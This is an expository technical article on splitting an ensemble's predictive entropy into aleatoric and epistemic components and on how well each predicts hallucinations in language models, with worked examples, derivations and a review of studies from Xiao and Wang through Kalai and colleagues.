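# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as signs of hallucination in language models

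## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and machine translation, write text by predicting it one piece at a time. They sometimes produce statements that are false or unsupported by their input, which researchers call hallucinations. One family of detection methods scores how uncertain each prediction was and flags outputs whose score passes a threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods. The main attraction of the methods is that they need no outside source of facts.

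When several models make a prediction together, as an ensemble, their uncertainty has two parts: the spread of each model's probability over possible words, and the disagreement between models. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, claimed from experiments in image captioning that disagreement between models signals hallucination better than spread within each model does. This claim became an argument for computing the two parts separately. Later results conflict with it. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that in question answering the spread within models usually identified wrong answers better. The results depend heavily on what each study counted as a hallucination and how it scored the match between uncertainty and error.

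### From next-token probabilities to an ensemble

A language model works with tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them. Given the input and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. An image captioner that has got as far as "a man riding a" might give 0.6 to "horse", 0.3 to "bike" and share the remaining 0.1 among everything else. With x for the input and y₁ to yₖ for the tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

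p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

A sentence whose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. Kang and colleagues stress how much this differs from ordinary classification, where a model computes a single distribution over a known list of labels. For a forty-token answer, a language model computes forty distributions, and anyone who wants one uncertainty score has to decide how to combine them.

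Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is defined as H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over all tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a certain outcome has 0. A distribution that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has an entropy of 10.8 nats.

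Entropy alone cannot establish whether a model has made a mistake. Xiao and Wang divide the entropy sum into terms for suitable tokens and terms for unsuitable ones, and only the second group relates to hallucination. If a model splits its probability evenly between "bike" and "bicycle", and both suit the caption, the entropy is 0.69 nats even though neither word is wrong. A model that puts all its probability on one wrong token has an entropy of zero. Xiao and Wang therefore say that they cannot derive a steady relationship between entropy and the chance of hallucination, so they turned to experiments. They also concede that entropy describes a position in the text and not the token chosen there, so a right word and a wrong word drawn from the same distribution get the same score.

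An ensemble is a set of models, called members, whose predictions are averaged. If one member of a two-model ensemble gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, the ensemble gives it 0.6. A *deep ensemble* is an ensemble of neural networks trained separately on the same task, each starting from different random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Xiao and Wang followed the recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), in which every network trains on the whole dataset but sees the examples in a different random order. Training can settle on many different final weights, so the random starting weights and ordering are enough to make the members' predictions differ. The recommended default is five networks.

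Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried the older method of giving each member its own random resample of the data, which made performance worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from. Some ensembles in this literature are not deep ensembles in the strict sense. Vashurin and colleagues combined four pretrained models of different makes in one set of experiments and used checkpoints fine-tuned from a single model in another.

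Averaging the ensemble members' predictions hides whether they disagree. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and that the ensemble gives each a probability of 0.5. Every member may have given 0.5 to each token, or half the members may have been certain of one token and half of the other. The entropy of the average, called the *total uncertainty*, is 0.69 nats in both cases. Subtracting the average of the members' own entropies, called the *aleatoric component*, from the total distinguishes the two cases. The remainder, called the *epistemic component*, is zero in the first case and 0.69 nats in the second.

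### What counts as a hallucination

Kang and colleagues sort hallucinations into two groups. In a *faithfulness* hallucination, the output does not follow the instruction, contradicts the supplied text or is logically inconsistent. A *factuality* hallucination contradicts a known fact or presents an invention as fact. Xiao and Wang define hallucination as false information that the input does not support, which combines the two. The distinction matters little in captioning, where the photograph is the only relevant source of facts. It matters more when a model answers questions from memory, because there is no source text to compare the answer with.

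Many tests use a third target, a mismatch with a reference answer written in advance. Suppose a model has to answer from a passage when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the passage misprints the year as 1923 instead of 1932. The reference answer, copied from the passage, is "1923". A model that answers "1923" is faithful to the passage and matches the reference, but its answer is false. A model that answers "1932" is correct, but it is unfaithful to the passage and doesn't match the reference. The answer "it was 1923" is as faithful as "1923", but a program that compares strings of characters would mark it wrong.

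Studies differ in what they count as an error, and sometimes a single study uses more than one standard. For one set of questions about images, Vashurin and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the most common human answer. For their text questions, they had another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judge correctness. One of their two text datasets supplies a passage with each question and the other supplies only the question, so an "error" is closer to unfaithfulness in the first and to factual error in the second. A score that detects mismatches with a reference answer may or may not detect invented content, so it is safest to say that such tests detect *errors* and to reserve *hallucination* for content that is false or that the input does not support.

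### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The terms for the two components are older than deep learning. "Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (TU Delft, *Uncertainty Classification*). Aleatoric uncertainty is variability that no further information will remove. The usual example is the next toss of a fair coin, which even someone who knows everything about the coin cannot predict. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that information would remove. For example, someone who has forgotten whether the pharmacy opens on Sundays can phone to find out.

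A single object can give rise to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, consider someone who tosses a coin to learn its bias. With more tosses, uncertainty about the bias can shrink towards zero, but each new toss stays as random as the first.

Safety and reliability engineers made heavy use of the distinction before machine learning researchers adopted it. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the modern discussion to special issues of the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* in 1996 and 2004. Earthquake specialists included definitions of both terms in their procedures for hazard analysis, and a volume from the National Academies Press reproduces those definitions. They define epistemic uncertainty as incomplete knowledge of a phenomenon and aleatory uncertainty (the older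 spelling) as randomness inherent in it. That wording makes the distinction sound like a fact about nature. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines it more practically. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The label therefore depends on the project, and two engineers could label the same uncertainty differently without either being mistaken.

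The two kinds are also hard to separate in practice. The wind load on a building varies at random, but engineers know its statistics only from historical records. According to *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, models of the aleatory part are themselves epistemic, because they improve as the records grow.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, did much to popularise the two terms in deep learning, and they cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen for them. They describe aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about which model generated the data, which enough data will remove. They tested this on networks that estimate distance from a photograph. They ran one network 50 times with random parts of it switched off, rather than using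 an ensemble of separate networks. When they trained on a quarter, a half and then all of a dataset, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they gave the fully trained network photographs from a different dataset, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance hardly changed.

If models hallucinate mainly where their training left gaps, then epistemic uncertainty, which grows in those gaps, should be the uncertainty to measure when looking for hallucination. Kang and colleagues reason this way when they call epistemic uncertainty closely tied to hallucination. Their example is a model trained mostly on English that has to work in a language with little available text. Their examples of aleatoric uncertainty are phrases with more than one meaning and questions with several equally good answers, where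 varied outputs are not a fault in the model.

But the argument holds only if the computed components track the concepts and uncertainty tracks error. Bickford Smith and colleagues dispute both assumptions. They show that the two components are only estimates of how much uncertainty further data would or would not remove, and that these estimates can be highly inaccurate, a point they repeat in the later version of the work, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025). They also object to treating a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy, because its probabilities are not guaranteed to match reality. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's practical lesson also applies to language. "Who won the race?" has no single answer unless the race is specified, so a model that sees only those words faces aleatoric uncertainty, but the user could remove it by naming the race. Vashurin and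 colleagues accordingly define aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that cannot be reduced with the information available.

### Correlation and AUROC

Suppose six outputs, three correct and three hallucinated, each have an uncertainty score. The correct ones score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the hallucinated ones score 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The hallucinated outputs mostly score higher, but the correct output at 0.6 scores above the hallucinated one at 0.4. The studies use two different measures of how closely such scores track hallucination.

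Xiao and Wang used the Pearson correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship, and it works with a yes/no label if "hallucinated" counts as 1 and "correct" as 0. In that case the formula comes down to

r = (m₁ − m₀) × √(q(1 − q)) / s

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the hallucinated and the correct outputs, q is the share of outputs that are hallucinated, and s is the standard deviation of all the scores. Here the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, q is one half and s is 0.294, so r is 0.68.

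Vashurin and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. Three errors and three correct outputs make nine pairs. The error scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.4 and the correct output scores 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and scoring every error above every correct output would give 1.

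AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while correlation also depends on their values. If the highest score in the example were 3.0 instead of 0.9, the AUROC would stay at 0.89 but the correlation would drop to 0.56, because one extreme value inflates the standard deviation. Correlation also falls when hallucinations are rare. With ten times as many correct outputs, scored in the same proportions as before, the correlation drops to 0.47 and the AUROC is unchanged. Hallucinated objects made up only 5.5% of those mentioned in the captions of one of Xiao and Wang's models, which may partly explain the weak correlations they found. A correlation of 0.3 in captioning therefore doesn't show whether a detector is worse than one with an AUROC of 0.8 in question answering. Even within a single study, one component can have a lower correlation than the other while ranking the outputs equally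 well.

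## How an ensemble's entropy divides into two parts

An ensemble's uncertainty divides separately at each position in the text. Its M members all receive the same input and the same preceding tokens, and member m gives token v the probability pₘ(v). The calculation starts by averaging these probabilities, token by token:

p̄(v) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(v)

The entropy of this averaged distribution is the total uncertainty:

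H(p̄) = −Σᵥ p̄(v) log p̄(v)

Subtracting the aleatoric component, the average of the members' own entropies H(pₘ), leaves the epistemic component:

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble members' averaged distribution, and the aleatoric component is the average of the members' individual entropies. The epistemic component is the difference between the two, which is zero if all members have the same distribution. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, use the same split but call the aleatoric component "data uncertainty" and the epistemic component "knowledge uncertainty". They also add the approximations needed to apply it to whole sentences.

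### Three worked examples

The first two cases below come from Xiao and Wang and use a three-token vocabulary. The third uses a two-token vocabulary and two ensemble members that partly agree. All values are in nats.

| Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, each uniform over three tokens | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Three members, each 98% sure of a different token | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
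| Two members, at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

In the first case, every member gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third, and so does the average. Each distribution therefore has an entropy of log 3, or 1.10, and subtracting the members' mean entropy from the entropy of the average leaves zero.

In the second case, each member assigns a probability of 0.98 to a different token and 0.01 to each of the other two. Each token's average probability is (0.98 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3, which is again a third, so the total entropy is still 1.10 nats. But the entropy of each member is only 0.11 nats, and the other 0.99 nats come from disagreement between members.

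The third case is more typical of real ensembles. The average is (0.7, 0.3), with an entropy of 0.61. The members' entropies are 0.33 and 0.69, which average 0.51. The epistemic component is the difference, 0.10. It is small even though one member is fairly confident and the other is undecided, because they do not lean towards different tokens.

### Why the remainder measures disagreement

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

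KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ.

The epistemic component turns out to be the average KL divergence from each member to the ensemble's mean. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) gives the proof line by line. It begins with the total uncertainty and replaces the p̄(v) in front of the logarithm with the average that defines it:

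H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σᵥ pₘ(v) log p̄(v)

The aleatoric component has the same form, with log pₘ(v) in place of log p̄(v). Subtracting it gives

(1/M) Σₘ Σᵥ pₘ(v) [log pₘ(v) − log p̄(v)] = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

In the third example, the divergence from the mean is 0.116 for the confident member and 0.087 for the undecided one. The two divergences average 0.102, which matches the 0.10 in the table. Information theorists call this average the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the members.

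The epistemic component cannot be negative because KL divergence is never negative. Since log t ≤ t − 1, setting t = q(v)/p(v) gives −KL(p‖q) ≤ Σ p(v)[q(v)/p(v) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0. The entropy of an average is therefore never below the average of the entropies, a property called *concavity*.

The epistemic component is also a *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone picks one of the two members in the third example by tossing a fair coin, draws a token from that member's distribution and shows only the token to an observer. Before seeing the token, the observer has 0.69 nats of uncertainty about which member produced it. If it is the first token, the probability that it came from the confident member is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, and the uncertainty falls to 0.65 nats. If it is the second token, the probability that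 it came from the undecided member is 0.83, and the uncertainty falls to 0.45 nats. The tokens appear with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.59 nats. The average reduction is therefore 0.10 nats, which equals the epistemic component.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so learning which member was in use would also reduce the observer's uncertainty about the token by 0.10 nats, from 0.61 to 0.51. In the first example, where all members are identical, the token gives no information about which member produced it. In the second, the token almost identifies the member.

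*DISCO* (2025), a paper on efficient model evaluation, proves the equivalence for a model picked uniformly at random from a list. This still allows some models to count more than others, because a model that should count double can be listed twice. When the members are networks that differ only in their weights, picking a member means picking a set of weights, so the epistemic component is the mutual information between the token and the weights. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as the information about the weights that one would gain from learning the true outcome.

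### From active learning to uncertainty estimates

The formula came from work on a different problem, choosing which examples a person should label next so that a model learns as much as possible from few labels. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) sought the input whose label would most reduce the entropy of the model's parameters.

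Computing that reduction directly is hard because a model may have very many parameters, and their distribution must be updated for every pairing of a candidate input with a possible label. With 1,000 candidates and 10 possible labels, that is 10,000 updates. Houlsby and colleagues avoided these updates by using the symmetry of mutual information, which implies that the reduction in uncertainty about the parameters equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This calculation needs only one distribution over parameters and the entropies of outputs, which are easy to compute. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it selects inputs on which the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions.

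Houlsby and colleagues contrast BALD with an older method that uses only total uncertainty. In classification, the older method can keep selecting points to label near the boundary between two classes or in regions with noisy labels, even when another label there would teach the model little.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, named the two parts of the formula "aleatoric" and "epistemic". They worked with neural networks that predict numbers and take a random variable as an extra input, which lets them represent complicated noise. In one test, they drew 750 training points from three clusters along a line, with few points between the clusters and noise that varied along the line. The epistemic component was high where data were scarce, but total uncertainty did not identify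 those places because noise raised it elsewhere too.

They then used each quantity to choose new training examples for 150 rounds. On the problem with varying noise, choosing by epistemic uncertainty led to a test log-likelihood of −1.79, against −1.92 for total uncertainty (higher is better). The gap was wider on a simulated control problem, where the scores were 1.18 and 0.57. On a third problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places, the results were almost equal.

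The control problem also shows that the epistemic component depends on more than the number of nearby training examples. Data were scarcest in one corner of the simulated area, but the component was highest in another corner, where an agent that crossed the edge jumped to the opposite side. That behaviour is harder to learn, so it needs more data.

These experiments support using the formula to identify which data a model lacks. That is different from finding its errors, because an ensemble may be wrong about an input even when more data would barely change its prediction, and its members may still disagree about an input it gets right.

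Depeweg and colleagues also divide variance into two parts. Kendall and Gal used variance to measure uncertainty about distances in photographs. The total variance is the variance of the members' mean predictions plus the average of the members' own variances. Variance requires numerical predictions, and words have no natural numerical scale, so studies of language models mostly use entropy.

### What it means to treat members as samples

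Both Houlsby and Depeweg worked within Bayesian statistics, which treats the weights of a model as unknown and gives them a probability distribution. A *prior* p(w) describes the weights before training. After the model has seen data D, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

A prediction then averages over all possible weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

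p(v | x, D) = ∫ p(v | x, w) p(w | D) dw

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) explains that neither formula can be computed for a deep network, so researchers approximate the posterior. An ensemble replaces the integral with an average over M sets of weights. If those sets were random samples from the posterior, p̄ would estimate the Bayesian prediction, and the epistemic component would estimate how much uncertainty about the weights remains after training.

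Training pushes each network in a deep ensemble towards weights that fit the data well, and so towards a peak of the posterior, rather than drawing a sample from the posterior. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the result as a sum of point masses, one at each network's final weights, and adds that researchers hardly accept deep ensembles as a Bayesian method. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) lists three problems. Two networks may end at the same peak, which then counts twice. Peaks count equally even when their posterior probabilities are very different. Good alternative weights close to a peak aren't counted.

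*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of uncertainty in El Niño forecasts, points out that even an infinitely large deep ensemble would not converge to the true posterior, because its members never leave the posterior's peaks. Yet the study also reports that deep ensembles outperform variational inference, which fits a distribution with a simple shape to the posterior, and do at least as well as ensemble methods that are guaranteed to converge. This may be because a deep network's posterior has so many peaks that visiting several of them is more useful than describing one accurately. Averaging also guarantees that the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the members' average loss.

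Some researchers think that deep ensembles are closer to Bayesian methods than they look. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) connects the two through empirical Bayes, in which the prior comes from the data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the Bayesian mutual information without a prior. Its method refits the model many times, each time with new random weights on the training examples, and applies the usual entropy formula to the resulting predictions. As the dataset grows, the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information tends to 1. The theorem needs regularity conditions that large neural networks may not meet. It also covers models fitted to randomly reweighted data, whereas standard deep ensembles train every network on the same data with equal weights.

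The split is exact for any list of probability distributions, wherever they come from. It applies even to the ensemble in Vashurin and colleagues, whose four differently made models have no common set of weights to be uncertain about. There the epistemic component is the mutual information between the token and the choice of model. But concluding from the members' disagreement that more data would resolve it depends on the Bayesian reading.

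The method used to obtain the members can also change the result a great deal. Depeweg and colleagues approximated the posterior of their networks with a method that has an adjustable setting, α. With the same networks and data, setting α to 1 gave a division similar to the one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treat as the gold standard, but setting it to 0.5 or 0 did not.

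### The ceiling on disagreement

The epistemic component of an ensemble with M members is at most log M. Since p̄(v) is an average of M probabilities, one of which is pₘ(v), it is at least pₘ(v)/M. The ratio pₘ(v)/p̄(v) is therefore at most M, and no member's KL divergence from the mean can exceed log M. This maximum is 0.69 nats for two members, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten. An ensemble reaches it only if no two members give any probability to the same token.

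The aleatoric component has no such ceiling. It can reach the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.8 nats for 50,000 tokens.

Because of this difference in range, total uncertainty at the most uncertain positions is mainly aleatoric. If a five-member ensemble has a total uncertainty of 5 nats at some position, at least 3.39 of them are aleatoric. Total and aleatoric scores will therefore tend to rank those positions similarly. Epistemic scores are also hard to compare between ensembles of different sizes, since a score of 0.69 is the highest possible with two members and less than half of the maximum with five.

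### Why small ensembles underestimate disagreement

An ensemble of five is a small sample of the models that the same training procedure could have produced. Suppose half of those possible models assign probability 1 to "horse" as the next token, and the other half assign probability 1 to "bike". Across all of them, the aleatoric component is zero and the epistemic component is 0.69 nats.

Two models trained this way will agree by chance half the time, giving a measured disagreement of zero, and differ the other half, giving 0.69. The average is 0.35, half the true value. With five models the average rises to 0.58, and all five agree in about 6% of ensembles.

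A small ensemble underestimates epistemic uncertainty on average because entropy is concave. Let p* be the mean prediction of the whole population from which the members are drawn, and let p̄ be the mean prediction of a small ensemble. The value of p̄ varies from one ensemble to another but equals p* on average. Since the entropy H is concave, the average of H(p̄) over many such ensembles cannot exceed H(p*), so a small ensemble's total uncertainty is too low on average. Its aleatoric component has no such bias, since it is a plain average of the members' entropies. The epistemic component is the total minus the aleatoric component, so on average it is too low by the same amount as the total.

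The shortfall is exactly the average KL divergence from the small ensemble's mean to the population's mean, by the same derivation as before with whole ensembles in place of single members. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) also distinguishes the disagreement within a particular ensemble from the epistemic uncertainty of the full distribution of models, and connects them through the chain rule of mutual information. It illustrates the effect with ensembles of random forests, each of which is a collection of decision trees. As the forests grew, their averaged predictions became more alike and the disagreement between forests shrank. This measurement treats each forest as a single member, so it leaves out disagreement among the trees inside it.

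Statisticians see the same bias when they estimate entropy from counts. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) gives its leading term as −(m − 1)/(2N) for N observations of m possible outcomes. The horse-and-bike ensemble fits this case exactly because each member is certain of one outcome and so counts as a single observation. For five members and two outcomes, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.10 nats, and the actual shortfall is 0.12. Members of real ensembles usually spread their probability across outcomes, so each provides more information than a single observation and the formula does not apply directly.

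According to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), most deep ensembles have only five to ten networks because training more takes too much compute. The paper describes this as a rather coarse approximation that is likely to miss rare kinds of prediction systematically, which particularly affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The bias is zero where all possible models agree and large where they are divided. Because it lowers some scores more than others, it can change the AUROC. In the two-member example, half of the ensembles give a token on which possible models strongly disagree the same score as one on which they all agree. An experiment with few members can therefore make the epistemic component look like a worse detector than it would be with many.

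### Uncertainty as expected loss

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) takes a more general approach. It defines the uncertainty of a prediction as its *risk*, the loss one should expect from it. Let p be the true distribution of outcomes for an input and q the model's prediction. Even someone who knew p exactly would expect some loss, because the outcome may be random. The paper calls this unavoidable loss the *Bayes risk* and treats it as aleatoric uncertainty. The rest is the *excess risk*, the additional loss from predicting q when the truth is p, which the paper treats as epistemic uncertainty.

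The definition needs a loss that rewards honest probabilities. A *strictly proper scoring rule* is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true distribution, and only then. The log score, −log q(v) for the token v that occurs, is one of these, and its risk divides as follows:

−Σᵥ p(v) log q(v) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

If the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3) and the model predicts (0.9, 0.1), the risk is 0.76 nats, of which 0.61 is Bayes risk and 0.15 is excess risk.

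Other losses divide the risk differently. The Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities, gives the same prediction a Bayes risk of 0.42 and an excess risk of 0.08. The zero-one score counts only whether the outcome the model rates most likely occurs. It is not strictly proper, since many predictions share the same most likely outcome, but Kotelevskii and Panov include it in their framework. Its Bayes risk here is 0.3 and its excess risk is zero. The model is overconfident, but its most likely token is also the most likely under the true distribution, so correcting its probabilities would not change its choice. This matters for detecting hallucinations because a decoder that always takes the most likely token can choose the right one even when the model's probabilities are poor.

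Nobody knows the true distribution in practice, so something has to take its place. Kotelevskii and Panov use the ensemble for both roles, truth and prediction. Either role can go to the individual members, with the results averaged, or to the ensemble's mean. With the log score, the four combinations give these excess risks for two of the earlier examples, in nats:

| Stands for the truth | Stands for the prediction | Members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | Three members, each 98% sure of a different token | Name |
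|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member | Ensemble mean | 0.102 | 0.987 | Mutual information |
| Ensemble mean | Each member | 0.118 | 1.978 | Reverse mutual information |
| Each member | Each member | 0.220 | 2.965 | Expected pairwise KL divergence |
| Ensemble mean | Ensemble mean | 0 | 0 | None |

The first row is the entropy formula. When each member in turn serves as the true distribution and the ensemble's mean serves as the prediction, the average Bayes risk is the average of the members' entropies, and the average excess risk is their average KL divergence to the mean. These two averages add up to H(p̄), the entropy of the mean. Vashurin and colleagues derive the standard decomposition in the same way. The epistemic component in that decomposition is therefore one of several estimates of excess risk, the one given by this choice of loss and of distributions to serve as the truth and the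 prediction.

Malinin and Gales introduced the measure in the second row and showed that the first two rows always add up to the third. The second and third are not capped at log M. They rise sharply when one member gives very little probability to a token that is likely under others, and become infinite when one member gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under another. Malinin and Gales also note that, of the three, only mutual information added to the members' average entropy gives the entropy of the averaged prediction.

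Kotelevskii and Panov explain that the best row depends on whether the ensemble overestimates or underestimates the total risk at a given input, which nobody can know in advance. In their experiments with image classifiers, no row was consistently best. The choice of loss had a clearer effect, with consistently good results when the uncertainty measure used the same loss as the training and sometimes poor results when it used another. This favours entropy for language models, which are usually trained on the log score.

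Kotelevskii and Panov also point out that some inputs may have no true distribution, such as a photograph of a pigeon shown to a model that can answer only "cat" or "dog". Using the ensemble as a stand-in for the truth also has a more general problem. The real excess risk depends on how far the prediction is from the truth, but the estimate depends only on how far the members' predictions are from one another. If the members all make the same prediction, the estimated excess risk is zero, however wrong that prediction is.

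## When each part should predict an error

The argument for using the epistemic component to detect hallucinations has three premises. First, models hallucinate where their training data do little to constrain their answers. Second, separately trained models disagree in those places because the data don't lead them to the same answer. Third, when several continuations are acceptable, the models agree on the probability of each, so harmless variety adds only to the aleatoric component. Each premise fails in some situations, and the failures are regular enough to predict which component should work better in a given experiment.

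### Suitable and unsuitable tokens

For a single distribution, Xiao and Wang's division of entropy between suitable and unsuitable tokens is

H = −Σ (suitable v) p(v) log p(v) − Σ (unsuitable v) p(v) log p(v)

If the decoder draws a token at random from the distribution, the chance of hallucination is the total probability of the unsuitable tokens. Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle, and the model gives "bike" and "bicycle" a probability of 0.45 each and "horse" 0.1. The chance of hallucination is then 0.1. The two suitable tokens contribute 0.72 nats to the entropy, and "horse" contributes 0.23.

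Xiao and Wang attribute the unsuitable share to tokens that are confusing in context or to insufficient training. They note that a near-zero chance of hallucination requires a near-zero unsuitable share. A near-zero share does not guarantee a near-zero chance of hallucination, because a token's term −p log p peaks at a probability of 0.37 and then shrinks. If "horse" had a probability of 0.9, it would contribute only 0.09 nats, even though the chance of hallucination would be nine times as high. The argument therefore does not establish a steady relationship between entropy and hallucination. Xiao and Wang offer only the intuition that a more spread-out distribution probably has more of its probability on unsuitable tokens.

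Computing this split requires knowing which tokens are suitable, whereas computing the aleatoric and epistemic components requires only the members' probabilities. The components would be a good substitute for the split if aleatoric uncertainty matched the suitable share and epistemic uncertainty matched the unsuitable share.

### Four cases

The table gives both components, in nats, for an ensemble of five members.

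| Case | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally valid answers, every member evenly split | 0.69 | 0 | None |
| Each member certain of a different date | 0 | 1.61 | At least 80% |
| Unknown birthday, every member uniform over 365 days | 5.90 | 0 | 99.7% |
| Every member certain of the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The valid answers and the conflicting dates both fit the premises. When five members are each certain of a different date, at most one can be right, and the epistemic component is at its maximum, log 5.

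The unknown birthday reverses the pattern. Wrong dates account for 5.88 of the 5.90 nats of entropy, so almost all of the entropy falls in the share Xiao and Wang call unsuitable, yet all 5.90 nats are aleatoric. An epistemic score can't distinguish this near-certain error from the harmless choice between two valid answers, but an aleatoric score correctly ranks the birthday as riskier. No score computed from these probabilities can detect the last case, a shared error.

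### Where training data are thin

The link between thin data and hallucination has good theoretical support for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nothing else about a person reveals. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) show that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, hallucinates arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. That share estimates how many facts are missing from the data. If 20 of 100 birthday statements are about people no other statement mentions, about 20% of further statements will probably be about people missing from the first 100.

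Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to questions and to models that may answer "I don't know". In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. Whatever the training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 0.2 and δ is zero, the bound is 0.19 for a billion training examples but only 0.08 for a million.

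The theorem guarantees errors where data are thin, but it doesn't rule out errors elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues also list other causes of error: models too limited for their task, falsehoods in the training data, prompts unlike the training data, and problems too hard to compute. Ensemble members trained on the same documents can all learn the same falsehood, even when data are plentiful.

Their example of a limited model is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" with "his mind". Since it sees only "out of", it must be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common. If every model in an ensemble is a trigram model that splits evenly between "her" and "his", the aleatoric component is 0.69 nats and the epistemic component is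 zero. Two equally likely valid answers would give the same scores, but here half of the outputs are wrong. The uncertainty is epistemic by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, because a model that used more of the sentence would reduce it, even though more data would not. The formula nevertheless puts all of it in the aleatoric component.

### Ignorance expressed as spread

Even when a fact is missing from the training data, the members of an ensemble may not disagree about it. Kalai and colleagues construct a learner to prove that an error rate close to their lower bound is achievable. The learner memorises every answer in its training data. For any other question, it outputs "I don't know" with the same probability as in the training distribution and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the possible answers. If such learners never output "I don't know", an ensemble of them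 gives the unknown-birthday case in the table.

The proof shows that such a learner exists, not that trained networks behave like it. But the definition of δ suggests that calibrated networks should come close. δ compares the total probability, under the model and under the training distribution, of all question-and-answer pairs to which the model gives a probability above 1/E.

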